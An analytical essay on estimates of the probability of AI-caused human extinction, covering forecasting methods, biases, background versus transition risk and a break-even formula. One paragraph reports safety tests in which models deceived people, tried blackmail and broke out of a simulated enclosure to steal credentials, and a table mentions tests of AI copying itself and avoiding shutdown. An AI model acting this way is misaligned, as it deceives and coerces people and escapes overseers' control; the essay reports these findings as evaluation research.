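No one can grade a forecast for 2100 in time for the grade to be useful, even if the forecaster's skill does carry over. Tetlock and two colleagues accept in *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) that ordinary tournaments suit the subject badly, because feedback is slow and good short-term indicators are hard to find. One proposed solution is to grade forecasters on how well they predict each other's forecasts, as the 2022 tournament did for its questions about 2100.

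In the method described in *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), the organisers pick forecasters with strong records and divide them into two teams that don't communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median answer, and the closer she gets, the more she wins. If she expects the other team to research the question carefully, her best strategy is to do the same and report what she finds.

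Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing might all settle on an answer that took little work. In their example, Anna, Bob and Charlie each predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious work. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that at least one forecaster always does the serious work, and expect that anyone who does it will reach the same answer, they have to do it too in order to win.

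To test the method, Karger and colleagues had 1,284 people forecast outcomes such as the weather, oil prices and Covid cases a few weeks ahead. They told one group that $100 prizes would go to the most accurate forecasters, and another that the prizes would go to those closest to a panel of superforecasters. In a third group, the prizes went to people drawn at random. The first two groups had almost the same median accuracy, and both did better than the third. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes the difference between the first two as insignificant. That is true on the main measure, which used people's middle estimates. On a second measure, which used their whole range of estimates, the group predicting the superforecasters did slightly worse than the first group, by more than chance would easily explain.

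The experiment has a bigger limitation as evidence about extinction. Participants were trying to match superforecasters who were competing for prizes for accuracy on the real outcomes, so the truth indirectly influenced everyone's answers. Neither team can ever collect a prize for being right about extinction by 2100, so the prizes for that question don't depend on the truth.

Karger and colleagues' own model shows how the pull works. A forecaster who cares both about the truth and about the prize reports a weighted average of her best estimate and what she expects the others to say:

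report = (α × own estimate + π × expected answer of the others) / (α + π)

Here α is how much she cares about the truth and π is how much she cares about the prize. If she believes the risk is 1%, expects the others to say 5%, and cares three times as much about the prize, she reports 4%. Karger and colleagues argue that forecasters with strong records won't adjust their answers this way, because none of them has a reason to expect the others to be biased. On AI, however, forecasters do expect others to be biased. The sceptics and the worried group in the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up spent two months learning exactly how the other side's views differed from their own.

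Narayanan and Kapoor add that the medians from the 2022 tournament are now public. A forecaster in a future tournament who wants to guess what the others will say could start from 3% or 0.38% and adjust slightly. Estimates would then converge over the years, which would look like growing agreement even if nobody had learned anything.

### Why a whole field might be wrong

Shared mistakes also distort surveys and averages, and Narayanan and Kapoor think these mistakes mostly make estimates too high. People become AI researchers partly because they believe AI can change the world, and that belief makes it easy to think AI might change it for the worse. People who forecast as a hobby overlap heavily with the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI.

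An example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that 1,000 people consider the arguments, and half arrive at a probability of doom of 1% and half at 19%, so the average is 10%. If a tenth of the lower group and half of the higher group go to work on AI safety, the field will have 50 people at 1% and 250 at 19%, and its average will be 16%. A survey of the field would then give an average six points higher than that of everyone who considered the arguments, even though nobody in the field reasoned badly.

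The same selection can affect the arguments. A community that worries about AI spends years looking for ways AI could go wrong, and fewer people work on finding reasons it wouldn't. A newcomer who reads everything available may then find the case for doom much better developed, but be unable to tell whether it is stronger or has had more work put into it.

Group loyalty can also affect the figure a person states. Narayanan and Kapoor say a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the cause within the AI safety community. Presumably the pressure is reversed among people who consider the whole subject silly, where a researcher who admitted to 10% would have to defend it. An individual's figure is therefore more informative when it goes against what her colleagues would like to hear.

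The suspicion of a commercial motive is newer. Hubinger's post appeared weeks before Anthropic's planned initial public offering, which could value the company at $2 trillion. Many people took the post for "fear marketing", according to Axios. A warning that a product might end the world also implies that the product is powerful. Others thought the post was a disastrous mistake by someone who had forgotten that customers and politicians were reading. If it isn't clear whether a figure like Hubinger's helps or hurts his employer, the offering is weak evidence that he exaggerated.

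Commercial pressure could also lead people to understate the risk. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but tell him privately that they are afraid. This is one man's account, and he had just resigned in protest. Still, an employee with a large shareholding has an obvious reason to conclude that the work is safe enough to continue.

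People outside the companies can have private reasons too. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers writes that he avoided thinking about the subject for a long time because he was afraid of what he would owe the world if he became convinced. He asks whether, if he came to believe there was a 30% chance that everyone would die within five years, he could look his baby grandson in the face without trying to prevent it. He had put off reading Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* for the same reason, having heard that nobody could read it and go on eating meat.

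Forecasters may also give low estimates because of the questions they practice on. Most questions that resolve within a year or two ask whether something dramatic will happen, and usually it doesn't, so forecasters learn to bet on things staying as they are. That habit works well for coups and treaties but would work badly for a technology that keeps changing faster than they expect. Superforecasters have underestimated AI progress more than the experts did, which makes it harder to accept Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to trust the superforecasters if one must trust either group.

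They acknowledge that people might underestimate the risk, but they find the reasons less persuasive and leave them out of the essay. Nobody has measured any of these biases for AI extinction, so a reader can't correct for them by subtracting a few points from an estimate. The biases are more useful for deciding whom to ask, because the view of someone who changed her mind against her interests and her friends' opinions deserves as much weight as the views of several people who didn't.

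### Whether a poor number is better than none

Harford reports that Hinton, in the BBC interview where he called 10% "not unreasonable", added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Hinton's statement is much weaker than "I believe the chance is 10%", since he might find 3% or 30% equally reasonable.

One response is that he should then stop giving numbers. The political-science newsletter Hegemon uses an old distinction between risk, where past cases show how likely each outcome is, and uncertainty, where there are no past cases to learn from. It places human extinction from AI under uncertainty and warns that a percentage creates an illusion of precision. It accepts percentages as long as everyone understands that they are subjective.

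In the Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, the blogger Scott Alexander defends such figures by arguing that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not how much the speaker knows. The right probability of heads is 50% both for a fair coin and for a coin that someone suspects is biased without knowing which way, even though the evidence is much better for the fair coin. Anyone who wants to know how good the evidence is, he argues, can ask. He also cites studies in which superforecasters' exact figures were more accurate than rounded ones, so that events they called 23% likely happened closer to 23% of the time than 20%.

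Alexander agrees that people should hold probabilities about AI more tentatively than probabilities about elections. But replacing the number with a word like "unlikely" wouldn't improve the evidence, and it would hide how likely the speaker thinks the outcome is, as Khan's word "optimist" did.

Alexander's argument works against anyone who says that a unique event can't have a probability, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't say that, and they mention his argument and largely agree with it. They object that the probabilities given for AI doom are extremely unreliable and that governments use them anyway. The studies Alexander cites don't address this objection, because they all concern questions whose answers people eventually learned. He gives his own estimates for AI, 33% in one post and 20% by 2100 in another, without saying in either how he arrived at them.

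Alexander goes too far when he says that someone with no knowledge should answer 50%. The answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. A person could ask about extinction, about AI taking over while leaving everyone alive, and about neither of these happening. Giving each 50% makes 150%, when the total should be 100%. Alexander grants that nobody is in this position about AI, since everyone knows, for example, that most technologies haven't destroyed the world.

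Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* argues, more basically, that no outcome could show that a p(doom) estimate was wrong. An estimate of 30%, for example, is consistent with humanity surviving and with it dying out. By contrast, in 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used burial records to work out that about 36 in every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. If he had doubled the figure, anyone could have found the mistake by checking the records.

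The same is true of a single forecast of rain, but a doom estimate lacks the long series of other forecasts. The outcome can still be informative, although the essay says that nothing could ever settle a disagreement between someone at 95% and someone at 50%. Suppose both mean extinction by 2050, and humanity is still here in 2051. The first person gave survival a 5% chance and the second gave it 50%, ten times as much, so survival is fairly strong evidence against the first person's view. The objection holds much better for middling figures. Survival is only about 1.3 times as likely for someone at 10% as for someone at 30%, so waiting would tell us almost nothing about which of them was right.

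The essay suggests studying questions that experiments can answer, such as whether a model that passes its safety tests behaves differently once conditions change. AI companies already do some of this. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* describes tests at Anthropic in which models deceived people or tried blackmail in simulated settings, and one in which a model broke out of a simulated enclosure and stole credentials to complete its task. But it is hard to get from such results to a probability of extinction. During the Covid pandemic, epidemiologists could put early hospital figures into models and compare the predictions with the deaths that followed. Nobody has a model that connects how often an AI model deceives people in laboratory tests to the chance that everyone dies. The experiments can still show that a step in someone's argument is more or less likely than they thought.

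### Who has to make the case

Narayanan and Kapoor look mainly at reasons why estimates might be too high. They argue that the burden of proof falls on people who cite high estimates to support policies that restrict freedom. Low estimates would need the same scrutiny if anyone used them to justify restrictions.

This has some force as a rule about what governments may do, but it doesn't establish how large the risk is. A court that acquits a defendant for lack of evidence hasn't found that he is probably innocent. Similarly, if supporters of a ban fail to justify their 10% estimate, it doesn't follow that the true figure is 0.1%, or that investors and other governments should act as if it were.

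Who is restricting whom is also debatable. Before a company can build a nuclear reactor, it has to show that the reactor is safe, even if the neighbours can't prove that it will melt down. If a laboratory's own head of alignment thinks its work could kill everyone, other people could say that the laboratory is imposing that risk on them. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably answer that reactors have melted down before, while superintelligence has no record of disasters. The disagreement is then about the evidence again, and assigning the burden of proof doesn't help settle it.

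In an earlier Astral Codex Ten post, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander attacks a cruder version of the argument, which says that nobody has any idea what will happen and that it will therefore be fine. He accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of this fallacy. Cowen had written that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, that extinction from AI is a distant possibility like every other future one might imagine, and that society should go ahead with AI. Alexander compares this to astronomers seeing an alien ship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Nobody would have any idea what it was going to do, but it would be odd to conclude that it was harmless, or to list a hundred things the aliens might want and give each a 1% probability.

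There may be a better argument behind Cowen's, that societies that went ahead with unpredictable technologies have mostly done well. That would be a reason for optimism, but it depends on which past cases one counts. It is also a forecast, so Cowen can't rely on it while rejecting everyone else's forecasts as impossible.

A low figure needs support just as a high one does. Gowers describes debates of this kind as having layers. The first is the objections that occur to people straight away, the second is the standard answers to them, and the third is the replies to those answers. In a recorded conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025, Gowers argued that AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. He now places most of what he said then in the first layer. A standard answer is that a chess program has no wants in any human sense and still takes its opponent's queen.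 There may be a good reply, but someone who puts the risk near zero should know what it is.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't commit the fallacy, because they never say the risk is small. They recommend policies that would do some good at any level of risk, even a negligible one, and they favour forecasts of things people can check, such as AI's effect on jobs. These forecasts still need care. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought it was of little use to policymakers, because the question defined intelligence by performance in university exams.

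Narayanan and Kapoor also say, however, that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. A reader commenting under the essay pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they know which policies would raise it. The reader also thought that a good policy should still help if the risk turns out to be high. That seems right, and it rules out many policies, because a measure modest enough to be worthwhile when the risk is negligible may be far too weak when it is 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor have shown that governments shouldn't restrict people merely because an expert said "10%", but to show that governments shouldn't restrict AI development at all, they need a separate argument about what restrictions would do.

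### A checklist applied to three figures

Anyone given a p(doom) can ask what event it covers, what method and inputs produced it, how wide the range is, and what would change it. The table applies these questions to Hubinger's figure, Carlsmith's original 5%, and the sceptics' 0.12% in the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up study.

| | Hubinger, more than 10% | Carlsmith, 5% | Sceptics, 0.12% |
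|---|---|---|---|
| Event | AI kills all humans by September 2036 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 |
| Method | None given | Six judgements multiplied together | Individual judgement, then two months of debate |
| Inputs | No plan yet for aligning superintelligence; AI may soon improve itself | A probability and reasons for each step, though few for the first and last | Their arguments, including that the worst harms would come slowly |
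| Range | No upper limit | About 1% to 40% | The median of eleven people |
| What would change it | He doesn't say | Evidence about any of the six steps | Independent tests of whether AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown, but only slightly |

Hubinger is clear about the event his figure covers but gives little else that a reader needs to judge it. GDN Online, a Bahraini news site, noted that he didn't explain how AI would wipe people out. He may well have a detailed argument in mind, and it may be unreasonable to expect one in a social media post. But a reader who has only the post can't check that argument, and should treat the figure as testimony that someone who knows the technology and Anthropic's safety work from the inside is seriously worried. That testimony is useful, and would be almost as informative if he had written 5% or 20%.

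Carlsmith's figure is the best supported, mainly because people who disagree with it can say which steps they dispute, as the superforecasters did. His later estimate of more than 10% is less well supported than the original because it came without new figures for the steps.

The sceptics' 0.12% comes from people with good forecasting records who had heard the other side at length, and most low figures have less support than that. It is also a very confident estimate. Suppose one of the sceptics thinks the risk of catastrophe is 10% if the main argument for danger is sound. To reach 0.12% overall, she can give that argument at most a 1.2% chance of being sound, and less if she sees any danger from other sources. She may have good reasons for being so sure, but her record on elections and wars isn't one of them, just as Hubinger's job title can't establish his 10%.

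Cosmos Institute reports that the investor Marc Andreessen puts his p(doom) at 0%. If he means that the risk is too small to bother with, he should say roughly how small, because most people would call both one in a thousand and one in a billion "practically zero". If he means exactly zero, no evidence could ever change his estimate, not even an AI taking over every power station in the country. Evidence can change an estimate of 0.12%, but odds of zero stay at zero whatever they are multiplied by.

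## Estimating the risk of a world that does not build advanced AI

To judge whether building advanced AI is a bad idea, we need to know the risk of existential catastrophe both if someone builds it and if nobody does. Suppose the risk is 10% if someone builds it. If the risk would otherwise be 1%, building AI greatly increases it. If the risk would otherwise be 40%, and AI would remove most of that, refusing to build AI is more dangerous.

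People who publish a p(doom) rarely also estimate the probability of doom without AGI. In a November LessWrong post, hadad (2026) complains about this omission. The post's title, *P(doom | no AGI) > 0*, means that the probability of doom is above zero even if nobody builds AGI. If humanity dies out in the next five years, hadad accepts, AI will almost certainly be the cause. But hadad argues that even if governments stopped all AI development, including by people in their basements once computing power became cheap, synthetic biology would continue and countries would keep their nuclear weapons, and either might kill everyone later.

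The central argument is that people have to get AGI right only once, but without it they have to keep surviving every other danger forever. It is aimed at readers who put the risk from AGI between 5% and 95%. hadad allows that preventing AGI may be a reasonable tradeoff for people above 95%, whatever else happens. hadad argues that everyone else, including people who think building AGI is more dangerous than not building it, should move some of their support from "plan S", which lowers the chance that anyone builds AGI, to "plan A", which lowers the chance that AGI goes badly.

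The reasoning is sound, but it doesn't establish much, because the title's claim is true for any risk above zero and the post gives no estimate. If the risk without AGI were one in a million, the shift towards plan A should be too small to notice.

### Background risk and transition risk

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risk (background risk) from step risk (transition risk). A family living below a volcano faces a background risk, which accumulates with every year they stay. If the only way out is a boat trip across rough water, the trip is a transition risk. They face it once, and it will be about as dangerous next year as it is now unless somebody builds a better boat.

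Asteroids are a background risk for humanity, which builds up over time, so an asteroid is more likely to hit by 2030 than by 2029. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a transition risk, which comes from making a change. Waiting doesn't in itself add to a transition risk, so whether to wait depends on whether people would use the time to make the change safer.

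Even a modest background risk becomes large if it continues long enough. At 9% a century, humanity has an even chance of lasting about seven centuries, and at 1%, about 69. Toby Ord applies this reasoning to his estimate of a one in six risk this century, which includes the risk from AI. He thinks humanity could survive only a handful of centuries at that level of risk, so it must either lower the risk or succumb to it.

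The same EA Forum entry also makes an opposing argument. Most existential risk seems to come from human activity, and human-caused risks tend to be transition risks. If so, most of the danger comes from moving to new states rather than remaining in the current one. But a world without advanced AI would still move to new states, because it would keep inventing other things. Some of those inventions would also add to the background risk. Once many people know how to make a deadly virus, for example, somebody could release one in any year.

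### What could go wrong without advanced AI

Mirror life is the post's main example. Many biological molecules could exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form. All known life shares one handedness for its proteins and one for its DNA, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at making one, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh's review of the field, *Extinction of the human species* (2025). They think it would probably resist predators and get past the immune systems of people, animals and plants. In the post, hadad guesses that researchers could work out how to make mirror life in 10 to 20 years and that a terrorist group or rogue state might release it five years after that. The biologists' appeal is some evidence that people can spot such a danger before anyone has created it.

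Engineered pandemics could come sooner. In the podcast interview *#72 – Toby Ord on the precipice* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord explained why he rates them hundreds of times more dangerous than natural ones. He said that a natural virus evolves to spread and kills its host only to the extent that this helps it spread, while a weapons programme or a doomsday cult would be trying to make something that kills as many people as possible.

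Nuclear war has the longest history of near misses, but it is unlikely to cause human extinction. One modelling team, cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh, estimates that a war between Russia and the United States could kill over five billion people, mostly through famine after smoke blocks the sun. Another team expects much less smoke. Even five billion deaths would leave about three billion people alive. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord says he knows of no scientific account of how a war with current arsenals would lead to extinction, though he expects the arsenals to grow. The larger worry may be that the survivors couldn't cope with what followed.

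Some of the danger comes from technologies that nobody has thought of yet. ÓhÉigeartaigh considers it plausible that undeveloped technologies are the greatest direct risk of extinction. This is reasonable, given how recently people invented their most destructive weapons, but the risk is almost impossible to quantify.

Humanity could also survive but lose its future under a worldwide totalitarian government. North Korea's rulers have held power for generations, and hadad argues that today's facial recognition could help a similar regime last indefinitely. If such a regime covered the whole world, its people would have no foreign country to flee to or get help from.

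Permanent stagnation is the most awkward item. Bostrom's usual definition of existential risk includes both extinction and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of humanity's potential for desirable development. A future in which humanity lived comfortably for a million years but never got far beyond today's technology might therefore count as an existential catastrophe. If so, and if getting further requires advanced AI, a permanent ban on it would be an existential catastrophe. The risk of not building AI would then be 100%, and almost any gamble on AI would look worthwhile.

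That conclusion follows from the definition, without any evidence about pandemics or wars. It also depends on what kind of future one finds desirable. Critics whom ÓhÉigeartaigh cites say Bostrom's picture of a good future draws heavily on transhumanism, the movement for using technology to go beyond human limits, and that most people wouldn't share it. People without advanced AI also might not stagnate, since they could still cure most diseases and settle other planets, but more slowly. Any estimate that counts stagnation should give it as a separate figure.

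### The published figures

Ord's table in *The Precipice* is the best-known attempt to list the risks side by side. He estimates the chance that each will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years.

| Cause | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars together | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
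| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-caused risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-caused risks, such as dystopia and nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |

Without the last row, AI, the figures add up to 9.0%, or 8.7% assuming the risks are independent. Subtracting the AI risk from Ord's rounded total of one in six leaves about 7%. Ord warns that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low.

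Only the first row is based on much data. Humans have been around for about 2,000 centuries. If natural causes had a 1% chance of wiping them out each century, their chance of surviving this long would be 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 540 million, so the natural risk must be far lower. Researchers cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh used the longer record of the whole genus *Homo* to put it below one in 870,000 a year, which is about 0.01% a century. Modern societies may be more fragile than earlier ones because they depend on power grids and long supply chains, but even a risk ten times higher would be only 0.1% a century.

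Engineered pandemics, unforeseen risks and the "other" category make up 8.7 of the 9.0 points, and nobody has a comparable record for any of them. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Exaggerating the risks* that Ord doesn't adequately support his estimate of one in 30 for engineered pandemics, and that other researchers' estimates are orders of magnitude lower. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, specialists gave engineered pathogens a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.01%. Ord's figure is over 300 times the superforecasters', although his also includes a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

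Other forecasters have estimated the total risk from all causes. In the table, a "catastrophe" is an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Who answered | Event | Any cause | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 1% | 0.38% |
| Experts, 2022 tournament | Catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 12% |
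| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Catastrophe by 2100 | 9% | 2.13% |
| Experts, 2026 panel, if AI progress is rapid | Catastrophe by 2100 | 15% | 10% |
| Experts, 2026 panel, if AI progress is slow | Catastrophe by 2100 | About 7% | 2% |
| AI models, AIRO | Catastrophe by 2050 | 8.5% | Under 5% |

The tournament's totals come from *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the last row comes from Harford. The "about 7%" is an estimate based on the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that, if progress is slow, the median expert attributes roughly 30% of the total to AI.

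Every total in the table includes AI, so none of them is the risk of a world without it. Subtracting the AI column gives a rough estimate of that risk, though medians don't subtract exactly and the tournament's AI figures come only from its AI specialists. For catastrophe by 2100, the remainder is about 8% for the tournament's experts and 7% for its superforecasters, so the two groups were close on the risk from causes other than AI. For extinction, the remainders are 3% and 0.6%, well below Ord's 9%, although his figure covers more than extinction.

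AIRO's 8.5% leaves at least 3.5% for other causes by 2050. That figure is for mass death, which humanity could recover from, so it isn't comparable to an estimate of extinction from AI. Someone could ask AIRO's models directly about a world without AGI, but the answer might be unreliable. According to the Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the institute had tested AI forecasters about a year earlier and found them significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones, though the models may have improved since.

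The probability of doom given no AGI can also overstate the risk of choosing not to build it, because it includes catastrophes that prevented AGI from being built. Imagine 100 possible futures, 20 of which never get AGI. In six of those 20, a war or plague destroys civilisation before anyone can build it. In the other 14, people choose not to build it, and one of the 14 has a catastrophe later. The probability of doom given no AGI is therefore 7 in 20, or 35%. But a government considering a ban needs the probability of doom if it imposes one. Six futures are lost with or without a ban, and if each of the other 94 would face the same one in 14 risk under a ban, the total is about 13%.

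### The break-even point

Let B be the risk of existential catastrophe over some period if nobody builds advanced AI. Let A be the transition risk from building it, and let r be the fraction of B that would remain afterwards. Without AI, humanity's chance of survival is 1 − B. With AI, it has to survive both the transition and whatever risk is left, which has a chance of (1 − A)(1 − rB). Building is safer when the second is larger, and rearranging gives:

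A < B(1 − r) / (1 − rB)

Suppose B is 9%, as in Ord's table, and AI would remove four-fifths of it, so r is 0.2. The limit on A is then 0.09 × 0.8 / (1 − 0.018), or 7.3%. Anyone who cares only about the next century and thinks the transition is riskier than that should prefer not to build. The limit changes a great deal over a longer period.

| Background risk per century | Period | B over the period | Highest acceptable AI risk (r = 0.2) |
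|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 1,000 years | 9.6% | 7.8% |
| 9% | 100 years | 9% | 7.3% |
| 9% | 1,000 years | 61% | 56% |

In the last row, r applies to the whole thousand years. If AI instead cut each century's risk from 9% to 1.8%, the limit would be 53%, which makes little difference.

On Ord's own estimates, whether building advanced AI looks like a mistake depends heavily on the period considered. In Wiblin and colleagues' interview, he explained his 10% for AI as a 50% chance that someone builds an intelligence greater than humanity's this century and a 20% chance that humanity loses control of its future if they do. The transition risk to compare with the limit is therefore 20%. This is far above the limit of 7.3% for one century, so building looks like a mistake over that period, but it is far below the 56% for ten centuries, over which never building looks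 like the mistake. The answer changes at a little under three centuries.

Two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to build advanced AI. How far ahead they look depends partly on how much they value the survival of people not yet born, which no forecast can settle. The formula also leaves out the deaths from ageing and disease that advanced AI might prevent, because it counts only catastrophes.

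### Problems with the inputs

The figures for B have no better support than the figures for A. Narayanan and Kapoor object in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that no validated model supports a p(doom), and this applies equally to Ord's one in 30 for unforeseen risks. Someone who rejects a 10% risk from AI as guesswork can't consistently cite 9% per century for B as a reason to build it. Someone who wants a ban because of an unsupported 20% also can't consistently dismiss the risk of pandemics as speculation.

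The ten-century figure is weaker still, because it assumes that the risk stays at 9% throughout. When Ord revisited his estimates about five years later, he thought climate risk had fallen, nuclear risk had risen and the picture for pandemics was mixed. Experts expected a Covid vaccine to take at least a couple of years, but several were ready within a year. Cleaner indoor air, and sequencing that can detect unfamiliar germs in waste water, could reduce the danger from new diseases further, and like the vaccines they don't require superintelligence.

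If the risk started at 9% and halved every century, B over ten centuries would be about 17% instead of 61%, and the limit on AI risk would fall from 56% to 14%. Ord's 20% would exceed that limit even over a thousand years. The risk could instead rise as more people learn to make dangerous things. Nobody can confidently predict which will happen over a millennium, and the case for accepting a large AI risk depends on the answer.

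The value of r is just as uncertain and could be above 1. AI is already speeding up biology, and Ord points out that chatbots could widen the pool of people able to make a dangerous pathogen. Very few people want to cause a catastrophe, but a larger pool is more likely to include one of them. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote a Harvard study, says that a very large AI-enabled terrorist attack would probably involve either a poorly safeguarded model or one that anyone can download. A ban on building more advanced AI wouldn't take back the models people have already downloaded, so some of this extra danger now also belongs in B.

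The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel provides the most direct evidence on r, though the institute didn't set out to measure it. The experts put the total risk of catastrophe by 2100 at about 7% if AI progress is slow and 15% if it is rapid. Subtracting the part they attribute to AI leaves about 5% in both cases. So they don't seem to expect rapid progress to make other catastrophes much less likely this century, which would put r near 1. At r = 1 the limit is zero, so no AI risk is worth taking for the sake of safety.

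This reading may overstate AI's share of the risk. Some panelists expected AI to be so involved in every path to disaster that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it, so they may have attributed to AI a pandemic that would have happened anyway. Even so, the total risk more than doubles. The experts also gave a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democratic economies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Without that assumption, they expected little change. AI may therefore also increase the risk of lasting tyranny.

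Nearly all the ways people hope AI will reduce other risks depend on it being under control and in the right hands. The formula accounts for AI causing a catastrophe, but AI could also leave everyone alive and do little to reduce other risks. Suppose that in half the futures where humanity survives the transition, AI is well run and cuts the other risks to a fifth, and in the other half it raises them by 50%. The average r is then 0.85, and with B at 9%, the limit falls from 7.3% to about 1.5%.

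Many people who want a halt want it to be temporary. The Harvard Gazette reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have urged a slowdown, and that OpenAI announced a pause in training its most advanced models over safety concerns. Neither is a commitment never to build advanced AI. If the background risk is 9% a century, waiting twenty years adds about 1.9%, so the argument about surviving every danger forever has little force against a delay of that length. How long to wait depends on how much safer AI would become in the meantime.

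A delay could become permanent, though, and hadad warns in the post that such decisions are hard to reverse. If a twenty-year pause had a one in ten chance of never ending, and never building AI carried a 61% risk over ten centuries, the chance of a permanent pause would add about six percentage points to the long-run risk of pausing. That is more than the risk from the twenty years themselves, so supporters of a pause have good reason to say in advance what would end it.

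Enforcing a ban has its own dangers, which belong in B. ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions the concern that governments could use the threat of extinction to justify pre-emptive attacks or authoritarian rule. A government able to check that nobody anywhere is training a powerful model would also be well equipped to monitor its citizens. A race to build AI could also lead to war if one country thought another was about to win, but that risk belongs in A.

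### A calculator that gives 99.7%

Lifeboat Foundation's *AI Doom Calculator* lets visitors enter their own figures for a world that pauses AI and one that develops it openly. It accompanies *If Nobody Builds It, Everybody Dies*, a book credited to the AI model Grok 4.2 and Sean Hastings, whose title reverses that of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. At the default settings, which Grok chose, the total risk is 99.87% with a pause and 17.60% with open development. Almost all of the risk with a pause is the 99.7% risk from superintelligence that people fail to align. The 99.87% figure isn't an estimate for a world without advanced AI, because the default pause doesn't prevent anyone from building it.

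The calculation assumes that a pause drives development into 12 secret laboratories. Each has a 38% chance of destroying humanity, so the chance that humanity survives all 12 is 0.62¹², or about 0.3%. With open development, there are 30 laboratories, each with an 8% chance of destroying humanity, and 24 of them share what they learn. The page gives a total risk of 9.7%. One can reproduce this figure by assuming that laboratories finish in random order and that the first success by an open laboratory makes everyone safe.

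Secret laboratories may well be more dangerous than open ones, but how much more dangerous is an assumption. If each laboratory carries an 8% risk whether it is secret or open, the risk from AI under a pause falls from 99.7% to 63%. The remaining difference between a pause and open development comes mainly from assuming that the 12 laboratories are independent, and that one open success protects the whole world while a secret success protects nobody. If there is a 38% chance that alignment is too hard for everyone, and otherwise every laboratory manages it, the risk is 38% regardless of the number of laboratories.

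The calculator's default risks for the other dangers are also high. Without help from superintelligence, they are 19% for nuclear war, 15% for runaway nanotechnology, 9% for physics experiments and 24% for engineered viruses, which combine to 52%. Under a pause, the calculator adds 12 percentage points to the risk of nuclear war to account for airstrikes on data centres in countries that break the rules. It adds nothing under open development for the risk of a war over who gets superintelligence first.

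The 9% estimate for physics is 9,000 times the highest probability of disaster in published safety analyses of one American particle collider. Those probabilities ranged from one in 50 million to one in 100,000, as ÓhÉigeartaigh reports, though future machines could be more dangerous. Lifeboat Foundation explains that experiments could in theory set off vacuum decay, a collapse of space itself into a different state. That possibility is a reason to study the risk, but it doesn't justify an estimate of 9%.

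Timing also matters, because help from superintelligence counts only if it arrives before a risk's deadline. Under a pause, it arrives after 21.7 years, just before the default physics deadline of 22 years. But another setting shortens every deadline by 15% under a pause, which moves the physics deadline to 18.7 years and triples the physics risk from 3% to 9%.

Visitors can lower the number of secret laboratories, but choosing fewer than ten brings up a warning that the setting is "very unrealistic". Lifeboat Foundation may be right that some laboratories would secretly keep working during a pause, but 12 reckless ones is only one possibility, and anyone deciding whether to attempt a pause needs to know how likely it is to work. If the pause stopped all 12 and the other defaults stayed the same, the total risk under a pause would be 59%, still much worse than 17.6%. If we also replaced the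 calculator's figures for the other dangers with Ord's 9%, left out the airstrikes and assumed that AI would remove four-fifths of that 9%, the risk would be 9% from pausing and about 11% from building.

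## Setting AI risk against the deaths of people now alive

The break-even formula leaves out the roughly 170,000 people who die every day, mostly of disease and old age, which superintelligence might be able to cure. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting for that chance. In his simplest model, any risk up to 97% would be worth accepting.

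Bostrom's paper startled readers because he had long argued that preventing human extinction should be a global priority. He hasn't withdrawn his view that AI could cause extinction, but the paper uses the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. All of them will die within about a century if nothing changes. The impersonal view also counts people who may or may not come to exist, so on that view extinction destroys an enormous future.

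Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to a bypass operation for a patient with severe heart disease. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which opponents of the race to superintelligence often use. The operation could kill the patient today, but without it she can expect to live only a few more months. Her decision depends on how dangerous the surgery is, how long she would live afterwards, and whether a better surgeon might soon be available.

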